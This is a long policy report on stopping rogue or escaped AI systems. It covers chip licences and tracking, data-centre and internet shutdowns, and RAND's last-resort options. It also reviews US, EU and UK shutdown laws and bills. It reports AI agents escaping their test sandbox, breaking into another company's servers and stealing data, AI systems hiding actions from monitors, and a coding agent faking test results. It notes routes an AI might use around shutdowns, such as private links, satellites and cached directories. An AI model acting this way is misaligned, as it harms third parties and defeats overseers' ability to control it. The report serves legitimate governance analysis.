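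In most emergencies, people would not need certainty. An agent's software can do little without a model, and a model needs chips, electricity and somebody to pay for them. A copy of Kimi K3 that needs 64 specialised chips could run unnoticed in few places. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so two governments have authority over a large share of the likely hosts. For a single building, the switch could be as simple as "literally pulling a plug", Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today.

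Scarcity is a much weaker defence against small models. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a machine to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, so 1,000 copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. An agent with no income could not pay that for long, but a criminal group might, and a worm that steals its computing power pays nothing. The model is also small enough to run on high-end consumer graphics cards, which are far more numerous than data centres and much harder to trace.

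Spreading across stolen machines has drawbacks for the attacker. Owners may notice a huge download or a processor that is suddenly busy all night. In Guan and colleagues' worm, the weaker machines also depended on infected machines with GPUs. If defenders found the GPU machines first, the others could not plan new attacks until they reached another working GPU.

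## Cutting off chips, power and networks

People can cut off an escaped agent's chips, electricity and network connections without its cooperation if they know where the machines are and have authority over them.

### Why chips are a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, with contributors from universities and companies including OpenAI, makes the standard argument. It calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" in a passage quoted in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it is a large building that uses a great deal of electricity. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas nobody can take back an idea that others have read about. Inspectors can count chips and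 estimate how large a model they could train.

The supply chain is also very concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Chips have since become harder to control in this way. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article against new export rules, reports that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Smuggling also makes counts of chips unreliable. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026, and American officials could not list where the chips are.

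### A licence stored on the chip

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, proposed a chip that works only while it holds a valid permit. The design in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a security module into each data-centre chip. The chip cannot run without the module's approval.
2. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a licence for that particular chip and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The module can check the signature but cannot forge one.
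3. The module checks that the licence is current and that the chip's built-in software, its firmware, is genuine and up to date.
4. The owner has to renew the licence periodically. The issuer can refuse, for example because the owner obtained the chip illegally.
5. When the licence lapses, the module blocks the chip. A milder design could slow it down instead.

CNAS was thinking mainly of export controls. As an emergency stop, a licence has the advantage that the chip stops when no renewal arrives, so nobody needs to get an order through to it. An agent that blocked incoming messages would also block the renewal the chip needs to keep running.

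The main drawback is delay. A chip with a 30-day licence could run for up to 30 days after the issuer decided to stop it, or 15 days on average if renewals fall evenly through the month. To stop every chip within an hour, the issuer would have to renew every licence hourly, and a fault at the issuer lasting more than an hour would then idle every chip. A licence also applies to a whole chip, so the issuer could not stop one agent without stopping everything else running on the same chip.

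### What exists and what would have to be built

CNAS found in 2024 that manufacturers already used much of the necessary technology. Apple uses on-chip security to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and Google uses it to check that chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Some companies sell hardware that needs a licence to operate.

However, manufacturers do not usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the attackers could include governments. One proposed defence is to scatter thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block checks the authorisation independently, so disabling one achieves little.

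CNAS suggested that companies first add a basic licence to exported chips through a firmware update, then make chips that show signs of tampering, and finally make chips that resist it. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

Other assessments are less optimistic. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives controls built into chips its lowest readiness grade, reserved for technology without even a working prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 proposed hardware controls and says engineers have barely examined the ones that policy proposals rely on. These assessments are compatible with CNAS's, because the parts can exist even if no one has combined them into a chip whose controls its owner can't bypass.

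Old chips would keep working after licensed ones went on sale. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip needed a licence and no old chip wore out, unlicensed chips would supply about 32% of the total after one year and 10% after two. Including CNAS's estimate of development time, licences would take three and a half to six years to cover 90% of computing power. The remaining 10% would equal all the AI computing power the world had when the first licensed chip went on sale, enough to run any model of that time.

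### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" in its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argues that such a switch is a single point of failure that the chip's owner cannot remove, and lists MRI scanners and air-traffic radar among the equipment that uses its processors. It also cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

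Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this. *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia executives the week before over suspected tracking features in the H20 chip.

CNAS's design answers part of the objection. The licence would not be secret, would not require spying on users, and would apply mainly to specialised data-centre chips, which excludes most hospital scanners. But the design still depends on the licence issuer. Someone who stole the signing key could keep forbidden chips running, and someone who disabled the licence service could stop lawful ones. Splitting the key among several organisations would make it harder to steal but would do little to protect the service from attack.

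### What Congress is about to require

American legislators have so far concentrated on tracking chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to keep exported AI chips from reaching China and other restricted countries. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June version of the bill by its House sponsor, allows several tracking methods, including site audits, declarations by a trusted company and "ping" checks. In a ping check, the chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. Because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, a chip that replies over fibre within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

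The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing. But at the end of November Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. This makes it hard to argue that tracking cannot work at all, though a determined smuggler might still defeat it.

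The bill would not create an emergency stop. The June text does not direct the government to require a kill switch or any physical change to a chip, and it does not cover chips inside the United States. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, tells critics in *The Chip Security Act* that the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This overstates the clause, which says only that the bill must not be read as requiring them.

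The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose consent was needed, agreed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

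### Which controls would help in an emergency

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, ask what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They distinguish the capacities to restrict training, inference, and post-training, which is the further adjustment of a model after its main training. Restricting inference is the capacity that matters when a system is already running and doing harm, because a ban on new training runs or chip factories would leave that system running.

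They list dozens of measures and rate how ready the technology for each was in 2025. The measures below are the most directly relevant to finding and stopping a running system.

| Measure | Readiness | Use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chip shipments | High | Show which buildings should contain chips |
| Data-centre inspections | High | Check those records |
| Controls at the data centre, including switches for chips | High | Stop chips in a known building |
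| Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium | Leaves fewer places to search and shut down |
| Location tracking built into chips | Low | Finds chips that have left their registered place |
| Controls built into chips | Low | Stop chips in buildings that officials cannot enter |
| Controls on consumer computers | Low | Reach copies of small models |

The grades are preliminary, and "high" means only that no technical obstacle remains. Someone still has to keep the records and carry out the inspections before an emergency.

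An appendix to the paper adds measures for an AI that has already escaped. Investigators could trace it through its internet address. Cloud companies, banks and freelance-work sites could require proof of identity, which would make it harder for the AI to rent machines, move money or hire people. Fail-safes in stock markets and power grids could limit the damage in the meantime. The researchers concede that tracing copies across home computers might be "effectively impossible".

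### Cutting off one building

Most of these difficulties disappear when the system runs in one known data centre. RAND's Michael Vermeer told USA Today that people there can simply cut the power or the internet connection.

Cutting the power stops everything in the building, but it also erases whatever the machines held only in working memory, which might include evidence of what the agent did. Cutting the network leaves the agent running but unable to reach anyone outside, so investigators can study it. Cutting the network is therefore the better first choice when an agent is attacking outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did in July, though it would do little to protect the data centre itself.

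Staff inside the building can do either more reliably than an electricity company can from outside. Data centres have batteries and usually generators for power failures, so cutting the mains might have no effect until the fuel ran out.

Vox notes that Claude and ChatGPT each run across several data centres. To shut down such a model, operators would need to coordinate to cut off every data centre it runs in. Operators may also hesitate because cutting a building's power stops every other customer's work there. Vermeer told USA Today that it might never be rational for operators to use the switch if they are not liable for the harm they fail to prevent.

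### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the opposite extreme, an AI that has spread around the world and threatens people on a vast scale. It covers only technical measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

The most violent option is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear warhead exploded high above the ground. The pulse creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. At full strength, it would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components, and more in longer wires.

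Vermeer doubts that an electromagnetic pulse would reliably destroy an AI's hardware. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. The power grid is more exposed. Losing the grid could deprive the AI of electricity, but the people trying to fight the AI would lose it too, and they might need power and telecommunications more than the AI did.

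The number of warheads is another obstacle. Each explosion would deliver more than three-quarters of the pulse's peak strength over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. The explosions would look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer thinks cutting power to the targets would be better if they were few enough to identify.

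He also examines three ways of shutting down the internet:

| Target | What people would do | Whose help they would need | How an AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Withdraw the announcements that tell networks how to reach one another | Nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the US | Find routes through smaller or private networks |
| Domain names | Disable the root servers of the directory that turns names into numerical addresses | 12 organisations: nine American, and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan | Use numerical addresses or saved copies of the directory |
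| Physical links | Disconnect undersea cables and the exchanges where networks meet | Operators of more than 1,000 exchanges and hundreds of cables | Use private links and satellites |

Disabling the domain-name directory would require the fewest organisations, all in the United States or allied countries. Most lookups would fail only after about a day, because many other servers keep copies. Software can also connect without domain names, which exist for human convenience. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic but would not stop all of it.

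An internet shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, industrial control systems and military operations. At best it would contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer thinks special-purpose AI tools might work better, though nobody has built them. One kind would spread from machine to machine, using up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Another would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This second tool could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But if the tool's makers restricted it enough to keep it under control, it might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and with fewer restrictions it could become a second rogue AI.

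Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He recommends preventing that situation and making plans with other countries in advance, so that many governments could take local action quickly.

### Data centres in other countries

A government can enforce a power cut at home because it can send police to the building if the owner refuses. It has no such authority abroad, so a copy of the AI system in China would keep running until somebody there decided to stop it.

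Chip licences are an exception, since an issuer in one country could stop a chip anywhere by refusing to renew its licence. That also gives foreign buyers a good reason to avoid such chips. In the Townhall article, a former congressman recalls that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He uses this history to argue against the bills now before Congress. The comparison is stronger for a kill switch than for tracking, because a buyer has more to lose from a chip that a foreign government can turn off. If customers moved to Huawei, the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to stop those customers' chips.

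An agreement among a few countries could close part of this gap. CNAS argued in 2024 that only a handful would need to cooperate to require licences for all cutting-edge chips, and named Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as important suppliers. China is not among them, and the others can achieve less as it makes more of its own chips.

Under an agreement that included China, countries could declare where their large data centres are, let inspectors count the chips, and promise to cut off a data centre if another country showed that a dangerous system was running there. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for inspections as ready. They also suggest using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a chip factory has closed, and similar evidence could help show whether a large data centre had shut down.

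The hardest part may be agreeing on evidence. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found that they had to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A government that receives an urgent request to switch off its best data centres will want proof that the request is not a rival's trick. Countries could agree beforehand what proof is enough, who may make the request and how quickly the other side must act, but they would still have no way to switch off smuggled chips in undeclared buildings.

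## Laws and bills on who may order a shutdown

In June 2026 the US government used export law to get two of Anthropic's models withdrawn, because Congress had never passed a law for stopping an AI system. Several bills would now create one. They differ on whether a company or an official should decide on a shutdown, and on how much harm must occur first. The European Union already has some of these powers, and California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024.

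### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to use its off switch in an emergency. The department would also write rules requiring the largest developers to keep a working switch, and would exercise both powers through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The bill uses dollar thresholds to define which AI systems and companies it covers. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must offer that system to outsiders through an interface or hosted service and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. DHS would have to update both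 definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the bill's coverage might change.

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, which could leave a gap. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so that model earned nothing in 2025. If the bill's phrase "such technology" means one particular model, a new model would be exempt until the year after it earned $500 million, and its developer might have replaced it by then. A court could avoid this result by counting a company's large models together. On either reading, the bill leaves out a laboratory that trains a very capable model but sells nothing, and it seems to leave out a developer that only publishes weights for others to run.

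A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down" or set how quickly the switch must work, so DHS would have to settle both. When it writes the rules, DHS must consider several milder measures, including throttling a system, disabling a single capability and moving customers to an earlier version. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, however, describes the bill as requiring the ability to throttle. DHS must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The four abilities do not mention training, so a company could argue that it does not have to be able to interrupt a training run.

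### When DHS could step in

DHS could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
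- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill requires deaths or damage only for the trigger covering unintended conduct. The other three triggers require no harm, and the bill defines loss of control very broadly. A coding agent that fakes a test result to appear finished is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Read literally, the bill would let DHS intervene whenever a covered system did this in ordinary use. The main limit is on what DHS can order, which must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

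The triggers also apply only after an incident has occurred. If engineers found that a model was about to copy its own weights, DHS could not act unless it could show that the model had already hidden something or pursued a forbidden goal.

Before giving an order, the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. After receiving the order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. DHS would check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress.

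A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

American aviation law has the same two time limits. An airline or pilot whose certificate the Federal Aviation Administration suspends in an emergency has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency is real, and the board answers within five days. Under H.R. 9917, the company instead asks the official who issued the order for a review. The bill also gives the order no expiry date and sets no conditions for lifting it, so a company that had repaired its model would need the secretary to agree to lift the order, or the court to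 do so.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, the fines would equal a year's model revenue after 25 days for a company that earned $500 million from its models, and after almost seven years for one that earned $50 billion. The fine is therefore a weak threat to the developers most likely to receive an order.

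Another clause excuses trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, with no exception for emergencies. A company whose switch failed when DHS ordered a shutdown could argue that it had a month to fix it without penalty.

### Whether the bill fits the incidents behind it

Lieu's office cites the Hugging Face break-in and the June export controls as reasons for the bill, but the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The break-in may have hastened the bill's introduction on 23 July, but it probably had little effect on the wording.

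That would explain why the bill fits the OpenAI incident so poorly. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The bill also covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out both problems.

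DHS could reasonably argue that the exclusion for testing does not apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents had reached the internet. Breaking into another company's servers was also not part of the test. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which need not be controlled. DHS's reading better fits the exclusion's presumed purpose, which is to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely. But a company facing a shutdown order would have a strong incentive to dispute that reading in court.

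Whether the bill covers an unreleased model is harder to determine. It defines a covered company partly by whether it serves outside customers, but its definition of a covered technology mentions only computing cost. Because OpenAI sells large models, its duties might extend to every large model it has, including unreleased ones. On a stricter reading, the model DHS wants to stop must itself have the customers and the revenue. The research model would then fall outside the bill, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, might not.

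The bill may apply most clearly to events in May that nobody outside OpenAI knew about at the time. Agents reached the internet without permission during training, and the bill's exclusion mentions only testing. A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If OpenAI had treated the discovery in late May as an incident, its report to DHS would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in. If OpenAI had started counting on 20 July, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August, six days after staff shut down the last checkpoint.

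The June case fits the definition of loss of control no better. When a user gets around a model's safeguards, the model serves the user's purposes and need not hide anything or resist being stopped. DHS could call this loss of control only by arguing that disregarding the developer's safety instructions counts as behaving contrary to them in a "high-stakes context". Congress could fix most of these problems by naming internal use and dangerous misuse in the bill and limiting the testing exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test.

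### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

A rival US House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. This power would apply to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, regardless of revenue.

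The trigger is much stricter than in H.R. 9917. The secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a weapon in ways that are not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. The secretary could act before any incident occurs, whereas DHS under H.R. 9917 would have to wait for a covered incident.

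Orders would come in two stages. The secretary could first issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could act without notice if the danger left no time. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, the government would have to show the company all the information it had relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

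A provisional order followed by one final order could therefore keep a model off for 135 days. During the first stage, a court could review the provisional order only if the company claimed the law itself was unconstitutional. To offset this delay, the bill sets clearer terms for ending an order. Each order must state what would end it, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

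An order would also reach further than one under H.R. 9917. It would apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with the developer, which might include a cloud company that resells the model. It would probably not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

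Even this bill might not have let the government stop OpenAI's agents. According to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, any model that breaks out of its sandbox has evaded its developer's control, so OpenAI would have had to report the escape even if it did no damage. But the commentary adds that the government could act only on large events. To justify an order in July, the secretary would have had to conclude that the agents might soon cause $1 billion in damage, though the known harm was a data theft.

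The FRONTIER Act would also prevent some repeats of the June letter. Its emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Because this protection depends on the reason the government gives, a future administration could cite emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, as the June letter did, and argue that the clause did not apply. H.R. 9917 has no such clause, so the government would keep all its existing ways to restrict a model in addition to the new one.

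### Leaving the switch with companies and network owners

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

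A cost threshold like the one in H.R. 9917 would address part of Paul's objection, because a specialised prescription checker should cost far less than $100 million to train. But if the checker ran on a large general model, switching off that model would also disable the checker.

Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused, arguing that legislators would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. An objection blocks only passage by unanimous consent, so the Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way, although the Sun describes it as officially killed.

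The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with organisations that have AI agents on their networks, whoever developed the models. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office says in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for listing every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents, while the standards would be guidance for everyone else.

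Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 9 September. It would not give any official the power to order a shutdown, but an organisation could cut off an agent's access even if the agent had switched to another company's model. The standards would help less against intruders like the agents at Hugging Face, which used stolen logins and would not have registered themselves.

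### The bills' chances in Congress

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Rep. Ted Lieu called in August for Congress to pass it in 2026 (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November, and he still hoped for a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

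Kennedy's bill had no timetable for a vote even before Paul blocked it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The Stop Rogue AI Act was still only a proposal on 18 November, when the law firm Crowell & Moring surveyed AI legislation in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The survey also covers a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Their bill treats the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down as one sign of superintelligence, so it would forbid the release of systems that other bills would try to make controllable.

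Democrats will control both chambers in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House if every member voted and no Democrat defected.

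AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and that in September he and the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord based mainly on internal and external safety audits. Legislators are now discussing kill switches among other ideas, but AP found no consensus on which would reach a final bill.

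The bill's effect on state laws is another obstacle. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevented this. A duty to maintain an off switch is not listed among the three areas, so even the original version might leave states free to require one.

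### California's vetoed shutdown duty

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to have the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" in place before training began. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, as well as some expensive modifications of them. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled.

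The words about control addressed a complaint from open-source developers, who feared liability for copies they could not shut down. They also meant that a developer had no duty to shut down a model it had already lost control of. SB 1047 went further than H.R. 9917 in other ways. It expressly covered training, applied to developers with or without customers, and would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer training or running a covered model. Each developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown. The order would have come from the developer, not the government, though the attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law.

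Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public false security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That argument applies equally to the thresholds in H.R. 9917 and the FRONTIER Act. It is a good reason to revise thresholds often, but a weaker reason to have no kill switch on the largest models, which were the ones that escaped in July 2026.

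A year later Newsom signed Wiener's replacement bill, SB 53, which now requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks. It has no shutdown requirement. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law gives the office no power to stop the model. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified on that ground.

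Newsom followed SB 53 with an executive order on AI in September 2026. A governor's order directs state agencies. The state would ordinarily need another law to require private developers to build an off switch and to fine those that refuse. Voters have elected Wiener to the US House, where he will take his seat in January. He proposes federal safety standards, independent checks and fines.

### Europe's stop button and power of recall

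Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or help run a power grid. Their makers must design them so that the person in charge can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. An organisation using such a system must also suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

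The user controls this button, so a hospital could stop its own diagnostic system without affecting any other hospital, and the underlying general model would keep running. The reference to a safe state, which the American bills lack, is useful because a system controlling machinery can do harm by stopping halfway through a movement. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

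For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest daily fine under H.R. 9917. Duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

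The Commission's power is broad but better suited to recalling a model than to handling an emergency. The procedure relies on requests for information, evaluations and, where useful, talks with the provider, and the Act sets no deadline in hours for withdrawing a model. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission would therefore face much the same difficulty as the US government if an unreleased model escaped from a laboratory.

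The British government refused in September 2026 to legislate for an AI kill switch. It could still use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting communications. These regulations can prohibit specified activities for up to 30 days, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers can make them only if existing law may not be effective enough. Nobody has tested whether they would apply to a misbehaving AI model that had not yet done serious damage.

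### Who should decide, and on what evidence

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, on the legal site Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but those voters may not want the homeland security secretary to control it.

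Developers have the best information and can act fastest, which is the argument for Kennedy's approach. But they also have the most to lose by stopping. OpenAI's staff had the evidence in June and let their test continue. A legal duty to have a shutdown switch would not have made them use it.

Officials don't share the company's commercial interest, but they depend on it for information. H.R. 9917's 15-day reporting period is far too long for an attack that lasted three days. The FRONTIER Act goes further by placing licensed independent verifiers at the largest developers, with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. Taking the full 72 hours would have used up most of the time between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and their first theft of data on 11 July.

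A cabinet secretary also answers to the president, who may have a quarrel with the company. This worry has some basis, since a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were illegal. An independent agency would reduce this risk, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed one for AI safety. Aviation offers a compromise. The regulator can act at once, and a separate body quickly checks whether there was an emergency.

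The evidence an official needs should depend partly on how long the order will last. Suppose that stopping a model costs $100 million a day, that a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, and that the shutdown would certainly prevent it. A one-day stop is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, because 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. A 45-day stop would cost $4.5 billion, so the chance would have to be above 45%. The figures are invented, but they support letting officials act on weak evidence for a short time and requiring much stronger evidence before they extend the order. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern, though its 45-day first stage is long for a preliminary judgement. H.R. 9917 sets no standard of evidence, and its orders are open-ended.

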